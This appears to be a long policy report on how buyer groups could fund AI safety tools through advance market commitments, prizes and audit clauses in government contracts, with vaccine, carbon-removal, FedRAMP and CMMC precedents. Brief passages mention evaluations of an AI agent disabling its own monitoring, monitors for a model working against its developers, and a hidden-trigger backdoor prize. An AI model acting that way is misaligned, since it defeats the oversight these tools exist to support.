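Measuring additionality afterwards is harder. The natural method is to compare the buyers with organisations outside the group. Lee and Conger point out that this can mislead when the programme also affects outsiders. If rival manufacturers improve their products because of the competition, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that the improvement would have happened anyway. In AI, where a few developers watch one another closely, there may be no unaffected group to compare with.

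Before announcing the purchase, a buyer group could instead ask several independent experts when a tool meeting the specification would become available without the group's money, and seal their answers until the contract ends. If most of them had expected such a tool within a year, the members would have a good reason not to subsidise the next version.

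## Promising to buy before the tool exists

Sweden's refrigerator buyers promised the winner of their competition a small first order, which was attractive mainly because the winner could then sell to a larger market. Many AI safety tools have no such market. An advance market commitment is a bigger promise, meant to cover the cost of development. Buyers bind themselves to buy or subsidise a stated quantity of a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a specification. Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) traces the idea to a 2004 book by economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster. They wanted more research on diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect people too poor to pay for a new vaccine.

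### The terms of the promise

Suppose a buyer group wants an evaluation that shows whether an AI agent can disable its own monitoring. Like any order for a new tool, the group's commitment to buy needs a specification and an independent referee. It must also set the price of each evaluation, the number the buyers have to take, and a deadline after which the offer lapses, so that their money is not tied up indefinitely. The commitment must be legally binding so that a supplier can sue if the buyers refuse to pay.

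| Arrangement | When the buyer pays | Who bears the cost if development fails | What the buyer gets from success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before or during the work | The funder | Whatever the grantee agreed to share |
| Ordinary order | Usually on delivery by a chosen supplier | Depends on the contract | The product |
| Prize | When somebody solves the problem | The competitors | A solution, but not necessarily a supply of it |
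| Advance market commitment | On each sale of a qualifying product | The suppliers | A stated quantity at a stated price |

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a $1 million prize for a car that could drive itself across a desert course. Every entrant failed, so DARPA paid nothing. A Stanford team won a $2 million prize in a second contest in 2005, which showed that such a car was possible, but nobody had promised to build DARPA another one. A buyer group that needs 100 evaluations over several years would want suppliers to promise to keep delivering them.

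Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market Shaping* distinguishes two related arrangements. A volume guarantee is a promise to buy a minimum quantity of a product that already exists, usually to get a lower price. An advance purchase commitment is an agreement with a single supplier. In 2020, for example, the US government promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, or roughly $20 a dose, if regulators approved it.

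### Why suppliers want the price agreed first

Once a tool exists, buyers can press for a lower price, because the supplier has already spent the development money and can't get it back. Economists call this hold-up, and it is the core of the model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), by Kremer, Levin and Snyder.

Suppose development costs $12 million and has a 40% chance of success. The buyers need 100 evaluations, each of which costs $0.1 million to deliver and is worth $0.6 million to them. Once the tool is ready, the supplier is better off selling at any price above $0.1 million than not selling. If the two sides split the difference, the price is $0.35 million per evaluation, and the supplier earns $25 million above its delivery costs. But with a 40% chance of success, its expected earnings at the outset are only $10 million, less than the $12 million it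 has to spend on development. A careful supplier would foresee this and never start, even though the project is worth doing, because its expected value after delivery costs is $20 million, more than the cost of development.

A price agreed beforehand solves the problem if the buyers can't reopen it later.

### The price a supplier needs

The agreed price has to cover the risk of failure. Let D be the development cost, p the chance that the tool works, h the chance that the buyers honour their promise, N the number of evaluations and c the cost of delivering each one. At a price P the supplier earns P − c on each evaluation, but only if the tool works and the buyers pay. It breaks even when

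p × h × N × (P − c) = D

and therefore

P = c + D / (p × h × N)

If the buyers have a 90% chance of keeping their word, the last term is 12 / (0.4 × 0.9 × 100), or about $0.33 million. Adding the delivery cost gives a break-even price of about $0.43 million. That is more than four times the cost of delivery, partly because the supplier gets paid in only 36% of cases. The price may look like profiteering to anyone who sees only the successful supplier. The formula leaves out profit and interest, and it assumes the supplier learns that the buyers won't pay before it delivers anything.

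Suppose two equal rivals enter. Each succeeds or fails independently, and they split the sales if both succeed. A successful supplier has a 60% chance of selling all 100 evaluations and a 40% chance of selling 50, so it expects to sell 80. Its break-even price rises to about $0.52 million. At the old price of $0.43 million, each rival would expect to lose $2.4 million, so at least one would probably not enter.

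The extra money raises the buyers' chance of getting a working tool from 40% to 64%. Spending it makes sense only if each evaluation is worth at least $0.66 million to them. At $0.6 million, they would do better with one supplier.

Designers of vaccine commitments have disagreed about the same choice. Kremer and Glennerster wanted to concentrate the reward on one supplier, with a cap on its long-term price, because their priority was getting a vaccine at all. The sponsors of the first real commitment wanted several suppliers, to hold prices down and avoid interruptions. Kremer and colleagues point out that, when a product is still far from ready, reserving money for later entrants reduces the reward for being first.

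### What doubt costs

Doubt about the buyers raises the price in the same way technical risk does. The results below assume one supplier and leave the other figures unchanged.

| Chance that the buyers pay | Break-even price per evaluation | Bill for 100 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.40 million | $40 million |
| 90% | $0.43 million | $43 million |
| 70% | $0.53 million | $53 million |
| 50% | $0.70 million | $70 million |
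| 30% | $1.10 million | $110 million |

This doubt raises the price for honest buyers too. If they fully intend to pay but suppliers see only a 50% chance that they will, a working tool costs them $30 million more than it would if suppliers trusted them. The price of $0.70 million is also higher than the $0.6 million that an evaluation is worth to the buyers in the example, so they would not buy.

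The usual way to stop a donor from spending promised money on something else is to put it in escrow, an account that can serve only one purpose. In Kremer and colleagues' model, the basic version of the commitment gives a supplier no reason to invest if the donor can divert the fund. The promise regains its value if the supplier can take legal action when that happens. A deposit and an enforceable contract are therefore worth much more to a supplier than a press release announcing a fund.

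Some buyers will find this easier than others. Donors' budget rules typically forbid indefinite commitments, and an agency without a secure legal basis, like the US centre that tests AI models, might not exist when payment is due. Rich AI developers could deposit their share immediately. A foundation might have the cash but need to show that it will remain solvent.

A supplier without rivals can exploit a poorly designed commitment by working slowly. With a tiny team, it might deliver five evaluations a year for 20 years and still collect the whole fund. Kremer and colleagues found that a simple subsidy on each unit gives a monopoly no extra reason to build capacity if the unspent fund earns interest. They recommend tying the money to a promised rate of supply. An AI buyer group could reserve the full $43 million for a supplier that can deliver 50 evaluations a year.

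### The pneumococcal vaccine

Donors tested the idea on a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia. The World Health Organization estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. In 2007 the Gates Foundation, Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia and Norway pledged $1.5 billion. Rich countries already had a vaccine against their own strains, and vaccines covering the strains in poorer countries were in late-stage trials, so the main task was to get companies to build enough factories.

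The commitment started in 2009 under Gavi, an international vaccine organisation. Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Gavi projected a need for 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund matched the share of those doses it promised to supply. In the first tender, in 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, so each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Gavi paid the money as an extra subsidy on the first doses sold. The countries receiving the vaccine also paid a small amount.

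By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, and by 2018 it covered nearly half of the target children in those countries. India, by far the largest, did not adopt it until 2017, and then only in part. The price had fallen to $2.90 a dose by the time Kremer and colleagues reviewed the programme in 2020. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, had qualified in 2019 and was reportedly planning to charge $2.

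By then, the vaccine had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. That is the effect of the vaccine, though people often credit the commitment with all of those lives. Companies might have supplied some of the doses anyway. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether or when the vaccines would have arrived without the commitment, or at what price.

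Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did, and shortages were less severe. They calculate that 67 million fewer children under one would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if coverage had grown at the slower rotavirus pace.

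The comparison is useful but rests on only two vaccines, which could have spread at different speeds for other reasons. All three economists had also served on the expert group that helped design the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews, describes the impact estimates as "spreadsheet empirics" and notes that the paper did not go through full peer review. Its closing note recommends checking how robust the estimates are.

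It is reasonable to believe that the commitment got more doses to poor countries sooner. The evidence that it could make companies invent something is much weaker, because the vaccines were almost finished when the donors made their pledge. This matters for an AI buyer group, which would often be asking companies to invent something. Later accounts can be less careful about the distinction. Stan, in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, writes that the programme accelerated both development and distribution by around five years, but the rotavirus comparison supports a claim about distribution only.

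### Frontier and carbon removal

Frontier, which the payments company Stripe launched in 2022, is a $925 million commitment to buy permanent carbon removal by 2030. Many of the technologies it supports were far from mature. It doesn't require a particular method, and has signed purchase agreements for approaches as different as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air and crushed rock that absorbs it.

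Nan Ransohoff, who leads Frontier, says that carbon removal had no market because the end buyer gets no direct value from it. Tests for bioweapons risks have much the same problem. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, she would use an advance market commitment only if

- potential suppliers are holding back because they don't know whether anybody will buy, or pay enough;
- the funder can at least partly describe the product but doesn't know who should make it or how;
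- the product will still need help to reach a long-term market after somebody invents it.

Stan reports that the world had spent only $30 million on carbon removal before 2022, so Frontier promised about 30 times as much as everyone before it combined. That almost certainly gave suppliers more customers than they would otherwise have had. But signed agreements don't guarantee that carbon will be removed, and the money's eventual effect will depend on whether the technologies become cheap enough for others to buy. Stan expects that to take billions of dollars more. A $100 million prize from the Musk Foundation was also drawing companies into the field during those years, so Frontier can't be credited with all of the industry's growth.

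### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

The UK government has adopted the method for AI hardware, though not for safety tools. It first offered £100 million for inference chips, which run trained AI models. The news report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector in $130M growth* describes a "first customer" promise, modelled on the government's purchase of Covid vaccines, to buy chips that meet set performance standards.

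In June 2026, the UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million and promised an award that summer. A further £250 million for specialised chips is to follow. It is unclear whether the government has since awarded the £150 million, so it is best treated as a planned commitment.

The chips will go into a £750 million national supercomputer, so the government will be the user as well as the buyer. Chips are also much easier to specify than a safety tool, but the plan's description of the commitment gives no price per chip, quantity or minimum speed. A supplier would need those figures, perhaps from the tender documents, to work out whether the offer covered its costs.

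It is also uncertain whether British companies will benefit. Ministers want British designs in the machine, but Raconteur's *UK AI funding* notes that the plan does not require the chips to come from British companies. An executive at Oriole Networks, a London company that makes networking equipment for chips, told Raconteur that the key change was the government "becoming a customer as well as an investor".

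The two roles can conflict. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced in November that the state had joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, which designs inference chips. If Fractile bids for the £150 million, the government will be judging a company it has invested in. A buyer group that gives a grant to one supplier and promises to buy from whichever supplier qualifies would face the same conflict, and should have somebody else judge which suppliers qualify.

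Little of Britain's new AI money follows this model. The autumn 2026 Budget included more than £415 million for AI security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) from the trade association techUK, but the items listed there mainly fund public programmes and institutions. An AI Challenge Prize, which will focus first on healthcare, gets £15 million. Another £80 million will buy research and development from British companies, and the government could in principle use some of it to order a safety tool.

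### Proposals for AI safety

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney considers the most promising category to be hardware for checking how people use AI chips. One idea, from the AI Futures Project, is to retrofit data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. Devices for this retrofit could help governments verify an agreement that limits training. Delaney suggests either an advance market commitment for a set number of them or a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality targets.

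If nobody knows whether the device can work, a prize for a prototype costs less than a purchase commitment and settles the question. If the design works but no company will build a production line for a customer that may never appear, a commitment is better. A funder could also start with the prize and announce the terms of the later commitment alongside it, so that the winner has a reason to keep going.

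AI control tools, which are meant to keep an AI system in check even if it is working against its developers, fall somewhere in the middle. Delaney imagines a prize for a monitor, built on a weak model, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget. A buyer group could instead commit to buying a set number of licences, at a set price, for a monitor that meets the same target. Such a monitor passes Ransohoff's tests fairly well, since the buyers can describe what it must do and don't know who would build the best one.

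Interpretability is better suited to small prizes. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered about $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model that Jane Street had sabotaged, and answers to a problem like that are easy to check. But Delaney warns that the field could change direction within a year. Buyers who had promised to take 100 copies of a tool could then be committed to an outdated method.

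Delaney is pessimistic about writing a detailed technical prize for alignment. A panel of researchers could decide whether somebody had "solved" it and award billions of dollars, but useful progress will probably come in many smaller steps. One commenter on the post proposed a $1 billion fund whose juries would judge each of ten years in retrospect, ten times over, and reward whoever had most helped things to go well. The fund would not need a specification, but a small evaluator would find it almost impossible to borrow against a future award, because it could not tell its bank what a jury in 2035 will reward.

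Prizes also give competitors a reason to hide early results, which is a problem in a field that depends on shared research. Several teams may spend money learning the same thing. Delaney proposes paying for partial results and promising failures on condition that the team publishes them. Purchase commitments give teams the same reason for secrecy, so a buyer group could set aside part of its fund for such payments.

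### Objections and replies

The greatest risk of promising to buy AI tools in advance is that the specification will be obsolete before any supplier meets it. If the buyers respond by committing to 60 evaluations instead of 100, the break-even price per evaluation rises from $0.43 million to $0.66 million. They could instead keep the order at 100 and require the tool to work on models released in the six months before the acceptance test. That keeps the tool relevant but makes it harder to build. If the supplier's chance of success falls from 40% to 30% as a result, the break-even price rises to about $0.54 million, a modest increase for a tool the buyers can use.

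As another safeguard, Kremer and colleagues recommend that, for products that are still far from ready, users pay a small part of the price. This acts as a "kill switch" if a product meets the letter of the specification but nobody wants it. If donors fund an AI commitment, they could ask each developer to pay $50,000 towards an evaluation. Few developers would then buy a useless evaluation, and the donors would keep most of their money. Low demand would be a less reliable sign of a useless product than it is with vaccines, because a developer might also refuse a good evaluation that would embarrass it.

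Kremer and colleagues also expect companies with nearly finished products to lobby for a specification that includes their own approach and excludes their rivals'. Politicians may prefer those products too, because they want a success before they leave office. One suggested solution is to launch several commitments together, some for products that are almost ready and some for products that are further off. Smaller, separate commitments would also limit the damage if one specification turned out to be wrong.

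Critics of the vaccine commitment objected that $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price had to be high enough for companies to take part, which can be well above the cost of manufacturing. Offering too little leaves children without a vaccine, which is worse than wasting some money by offering slightly too much. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was at least a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, although that figure depends on what else the money could have bought. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both kept supplying at $2.90.

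This reply is weaker for an ordinary AI evaluation. If each of 100 evaluations is worth $0.6 million, buyers who pay $0.45 million gain $15 million from a working tool, and buyers who pay $0.40 million gain $20 million. The lower offer is better unless it adds more than a 25% risk of refusal. The higher offer makes more sense if the buyers also count the public harm that a test could prevent, which may be many times the test's price. Otherwise, they should collect cost estimates and invite several suppliers to bid before fixing the terms.

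Money in escrow can't pay for anything else while the buyers wait. If $43 million sits idle for three years when it could have earned 5% a year, the buyers lose about $6.8 million. Holding the money in safe bonds would recover much of that, and the whole fund returns to the buyers if nobody succeeds. The more serious loss is the work that the money could have funded through grants in the meantime.

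Delaney argues the opposite, that delay is an advantage. A funder whose investments are growing quickly can pay a prize later with money that has more than doubled. A commenter replied that this is true only if the funder expects a higher return than the innovator. If both can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to the innovator than £1 million today.

The commenter's point applies to any small evaluator that has to borrow. If investors want 20% a year and the $12 million is outstanding for two years, the supplier must recover about $17.3 million, and its break-even price rises from $0.43 million to $0.58 million. A buyer group with a lower cost of capital can save much of that difference by paying part of the development cost itself. If it contributes $6 million at the start, the break-even price before interest falls to about $0.27 million. But the group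 loses its $6 million if the tool fails, and it has to choose whom to fund before it knows who will succeed. Renaissance Philanthropy says a main advantage of paying only for results is that buyers avoid this choice, because a supplier that risks its own money probably believes in its idea. When the group pays half in advance, the supplier's remaining investment is still some evidence of that belief, and a 30-person evaluator can compete with a company that can finance the whole project itself.

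## Requiring audits from companies that sell AI to government

Governments can create work for AI auditors without paying them. A city or ministry that buys an AI system can require the supplier to have it audited and to pay for the audit. Buyers can pool this requirement by using the same contract clause, without a common fund or joint order. An auditor paid by the supplier may be too lenient, but the buyers can at least decide what the auditor has to check.

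### Twenty cities with one clause

Suppose an audit costs a developer $3 million and stays valid for a year. A contract with one city earns the developer $0.2 million a year before the cost of the audit. If only that city demands an audit, the developer would lose $2.8 million by complying, so it walks away. If twenty cities demand the same audit, their contracts bring in $4 million, and the developer complies and keeps $1 million. It breaks even at 15 cities. In general, a developer gains by complying when

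n × m × T > A

where n is the number of buyers with the clause, m the yearly earnings from each, T the number of years the audit stays valid and A its cost. If the cities accept an audit for three years, six of them are enough. But by the third year the developer may have replaced the model that the auditor examined.

The same audit report has to satisfy every city. If twenty cities each wrote a different clause, the developer might need twenty audits, which would cost $60 million. The GovAI Coalition, whose members already share contract clauses, could write a common one. The first city to adopt it would still risk losing its supplier, so the clause could take effect only once, say, 18 cities have signed.

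The developer may also pass on the cost. A $3 million audit spread over twenty contracts adds $150,000 a year to each city's bill. Smaller suppliers might stop selling to the cities, which would leave the cities with fewer to choose from. A startup that sells to only eight of the cities earns $1.6 million from them, too little to pay for the audit. A lighter $0.5 million audit for low-risk uses would let the startup stay.

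Many cities buy AI from software companies that build on another developer's model. These companies should be able to rely on that developer's audit of the model and pay only for checks on what they added. Otherwise, ten companies might each pay for an audit of the same model.

### What the clause has to settle

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. Under their proposal, the government would state which of the four assurance levels discussed earlier the audit must meet, the risks it must cover and the accreditation the auditor needs. They warn against demanding more than auditors can deliver, because that encourages corner-cutting. Auditors can't yet deliver either of the top two levels, so a clause that required one today would have this effect.

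The clause also needs a standard to audit against. Existing regulations generally require developers to have a safety policy but contain few substantive standards for it. If the audit only checks whether a supplier follows its own policy, a supplier with a weak policy will pass easily. A city buying a chatbot for benefit claims could instead set a maximum rate of wrong answers about eligibility and require tests in each language its residents use.

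The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues want does not yet exist. Until it does, the buyers could list the expertise the audit team needs and require the team to disclose financial ties to the supplier. They should also protect the auditor, because a small firm may decline to audit the riskiest systems if a developer could sue it over an unwelcome finding. The contract could bar the supplier from suing over work done in good faith.

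An audit can become outdated before its expiry date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to state the assumptions behind them and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an audit might last a year but lapse immediately if the supplier switches to a different model.

The full audit report may contain trade secrets or security details. Brundage and colleagues propose giving it to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. Twenty cities could jointly appoint one expert to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

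Buyers should settle the terms of publication before the audit starts. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit that their organisation, Eticas, delivered in March 2020. Eticas found that a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risks mostly detected poverty. Nobody released the full report. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in stricter rules, but an unpublished report is still of little use to other buyers.

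### FedRAMP and the problem of reading the reports

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has vetted the security of cloud services for US agencies for roughly 15 years. Under its traditional process, a supplier had to hire an outside assessor, assemble a file of hundreds or thousands of pages, and find an agency to sponsor it before FedRAMP would consider its application, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). ExecutiveBiz's *RegScale CISO Discusses FedRAMP 20x* puts the usual time to authorisation at 18 to 24 months.

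Much of the delay came after the assessors had finished. In late 2024, more than 100 services were waiting for a final government review, and fewer than 20 of FedRAMP's 80-plus staff were working on assessments. Its director, Pete Waterman, said FedRAMP then moved almost everyone to work supporting the reviews and cleared the backlog in six months. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the average review took under 30 days, down from a year, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026).

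The difficulty of finding a sponsor was harder to fix, because the first agency to approve a service had to do a lot of work. Jamison (2026) reports in *FedRAMP Proposes Program Certification Framework for Cloud Providers* that some suppliers invested in the process and then lost their sponsor or never found one, because agencies were short of staff and money. Cities that require AI audits could cause the same problem. A developer might spend $3 million on a report and then wait months for it to be reviewed by an official who can understand it.

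A new process, FedRAMP 20x, lets suppliers apply without a sponsor. They show how their security practices match a set of key indicators, and FedRAMP aims to check more than 80% of requirements automatically. Pilot participants got authorisations in under two months, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). But the pilots were small and unusually well supported. About ten suppliers took part in the first, and when three of them began the second, FedRAMP leaders spent five to six hours with each. By May 2026, most agencies had not reviewed a file in the new format.

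FedRAMP finalised the 20x rules in June (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). In November the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at the class closest to the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). That certificate covers the security of Perplexity's cloud service, not whether its AI gives dangerous advice. Software can check continuously whether a supplier has installed its security updates, but automating a check for deception would be much harder.

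### CMMC and the shortage of assessors

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the closest precedent for a large audit requirement, and it has gone badly so far. Since 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow federal cybersecurity standards. For years the Pentagon mostly accepted their word that they were complying. When its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were breaking the rules, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

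CMMC has three levels. At the lowest level, companies assess themselves against 15 requirements each year. At the second, a company that handles sensitive defence information must meet 110 requirements and hire an accredited outside assessor every three years. At the third, government staff check 24 further requirements. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that a company must have the required status when it wins the contract.

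*GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that about 80,000 contractors needed the second level. In late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations with 633 certified assessors. If all 80,000 contractors needed an outside assessment every three years, each assessor would have to complete about 42 a year, even if each assessment took only one assessor. GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the scheme's purpose.

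The supply of assessors grew slowly in response to the coming demand. By May 2026 there were 103 assessment organisations, 12% more than in December. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported long waits, and quoted one industry executive's estimate that only about 1% of the companies that needed the second level had reached it. A 2025 audit also concluded that the Pentagon had not properly applied its procedures for making sure assessors were eligible, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*.

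The Pentagon estimated that a first assessment at the second level would cost a small company about $102,000, of which only $31,000 would go to the assessor and the rest to preparation, paperwork and staff time. The estimate excluded the cost of fixing weak security, which the Pentagon assumed companies had already done. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, estimated total costs of up to about $594,000. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported that one five-person company told Congress it had been quoted just under $200,000.

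The twenty-city example may therefore be too optimistic. If the auditor's fee were $3 million and made up the same share of the total cost as in the Pentagon's estimate, the developer would spend nearly $10 million, and about 50 cities would have to adopt the clause. The ratio for AI could be very different, but a buyer group should ask developers about their own staff costs before deciding how many members it needs.

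CSIS also notes that a company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete, which favours companies that already comply. If five AI developers each need a $3 million audit to bid for one contract, they spend $15 million in total and four of them don't win it. A city buying AI could avoid some of this expense by choosing a supplier first and giving it six months to pass an audit before the system goes into use, with the city free to cancel if the supplier fails.

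### The suspension and its effects

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its cybersecurity certification program (CMMC), four months before that phase was to make outside assessments widespread. It kept the self-assessments and began a 60-day review, according to *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026). Under a 3 September memo, contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments. The review drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer said the program should rely less on assessments at a single point in time.

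Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. One contractor told Congress that the task force thought clearer marking of sensitive information could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Unclear marking leads companies to protect whole sets of documents when only a few are sensitive. Large contractors have also demanded the second level from small subcontractors whose work did not need it. An AI audit clause could similarly spread from systems that decide who gets welfare payments to software that summarises meetings, unless the buyers list the uses it covers.

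After the Pentagon paused its requirements, 78.2% of respondents to a survey by Redspin, a firm that assesses contractors, were continuing towards certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said that their main contractors had paused their own requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin benefits from continued demand for certification, and companies that care about it may have been more likely to answer. Still, large private customers can sustain some demand when a government changes its mind. The suspension may nevertheless make auditors more cautious about hiring.

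Self-assessment costs little, but its main safeguard is the threat of later punishment. In November 2026 two related defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that included inaccurate cybersecurity assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The alleged false claims for payment ran from January 2018 to October 2024. A penalty that comes years later would be a poor safeguard for AI models that developers replace within months.

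Governments could also use their own inspectors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and documented over 800 violations at contractors cleared for classified work, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). CMMC's second level could have needed nearly six times as many assessments a year, which probably helps explain why the Pentagon turned to private firms. Government inspection is more practical for the most advanced AI models because only a few companies develop them, provided governments can hire the inspectors.

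### Federal purchasing rules and interpretable AI

Federal pricing rules affect who pays for an audit. An April 2026 executive order made fixed-price contracts, or contracts that tie profit to performance, the default across the executive branch, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*. Under a fixed price, a supplier has to include the expected cost of an audit in its bid and bears any overrun. The buyer could reduce the supplier's risk by making the audit a separately priced item.

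The Pentagon is still open to some outside checks. Eleven days after the memo on CMMC, another memo directed it to accept an independent accounting firm's certification of a contractor's business systems in place of its own review. Such certification is easier to arrange because a large accounting profession already exists to do the work.

Governments could also favour safer systems without requiring an audit. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that agencies prefer more interpretable AI systems, especially for high-stakes uses. When comparing bids, an agency would treat a system as more expensive if how it works is poorly understood. For example, if it added $2 million to a $10 million bid for an opaque system, an $11 million bid for a more interpretable one would win.

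The $2 million is hard to justify. FAS acknowledges that its proposal needs a ranking of developers' interpretability efforts, which is currently hard to define, and suggests that the US standards institute, NIST, could develop measures. Until those exist, suppliers could compete by producing impressive explanations from which the buyer learns little. The best tools in AuditBench did not use the model's internals, so it would be safer for now to give suppliers extra credit for fixing faults that an independent tester can find.

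Purchasing rules affect only companies that want government contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that some leading developers do not sell to government agencies, and that some do not prioritise releasing products. A company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally could ignore the audit requirement.

### Building auditors where the systems run

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The UK, by contrast, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main shortage is of funded demand, and that auditors will appear when somebody has to hire them. They mainly want development banks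 and foundations to make evaluation a condition of their funding, but they also call public procurement a powerful tool that survives changes of government better than AI laws do.

There is some historical evidence that requirements can create the profession needed to meet them. According to the paper, US securities laws in the 1930s largely created the modern financial audit industry, and environmental rules attached to development loans created a profession of environmental assessors. CMMC suggests that demand alone may not produce enough auditors by a government's deadline. A country could begin by requiring audits of a few high-stakes systems and extend the clause to others as auditors gain experience.

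A small country may also have little influence over a foreign supplier. If it provides 1% of a developer's revenue, the developer can refuse the audit clause, just as it would refuse a single city's. Refusing would be harder if several countries used the same clause. The clause would also need to reserve some of the work for local auditors. Otherwise, a foreign supplier could hire a firm in London, and no one in the country would gain auditing skills.

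Local audits can cost less than $3 million. Eticas says its audits and assessments in these regions were small jobs with modest budgets, and that most evaluation depends more on what happens to the people affected than on access to the model's inner workings. A ministry could check whether a welfare system wrongly rejects rural applicants by comparing its decisions with a sample of cases officials have reviewed by hand. If that cost $100,000, the supplier could pay for it out of a single contract that earned $200,000. Ministries would then gain more from sharing methods and tests in local languages than from bargaining together.

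## When there are only a few buyers

The cities in the earlier example needed to buy together because the developers that sell to them are much larger than they are. In the market for evaluations, the buyers have more bargaining power. A few very rich developers and a few government institutes account for most of the demand, while most evaluators are small. If these buyers combine, they could weaken the evaluators, even though they want more evaluators to choose from.

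### How one buyer can shrink the market

A market with a single buyer is a monopsony. Suppose evaluation teams will work for a year at a price of

P = 0.2 + 0.02q

where P is the price per team in millions of dollars and q is the number of teams. The price rises because each extra team has to leave better-paid work. Every team gets the same price, and each is worth $1 million to the buyers.

If many buyers compete, they bid the price up to $1 million, which attracts 40 teams. A single buyer stops at 20 teams, which cost $0.6 million each, or $12 million in total. To attract a 21st, it would have to pay all 21 teams $0.62 million each, or $13.02 million in total. The extra team would add $1.02 million to the total cost but be worth only $1 million.

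Five developers that buy separately fall between these cases, because each is large enough to push up the price it pays. If n equal buyers each choose how many teams to hire, taking the others' orders as given, they hire 40 × n/(n + 1) teams in total.

| Buyers | Teams hired | Price per team | Buyers' total gain | Evaluators' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, competing | 40 | $1 million | $0 | $16 million |
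| Five, separate | About 33 | $0.87 million | $4.4 million | $11.1 million |
| One pool | 20 | $0.6 million | $8 million | $4 million |

If the five developers form a pool, they nearly double their own gain, but 13 teams leave the market. A purchasing manager told to get the best value for members would produce this result without anyone intending it. Competition law limits what rival developers may agree to, but a government or foundation that bought for everyone could have the same effect.

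Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay assessors in place of the developers, to cut the financial tie between a developer and its assessor. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The 40 teams in the example cost $40 million a year in total, so one large contributor could pay for the whole market. But if the fund replaced the developers' own purchases, it would become the only buyer.

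The available signs of buyers' power concern contract terms, not prices. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. An evaluator that dislikes one developer's terms can look for work with another, but it would have no alternative if all the developers formed a pool and adopted the same terms.

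### When a pool makes the market grow

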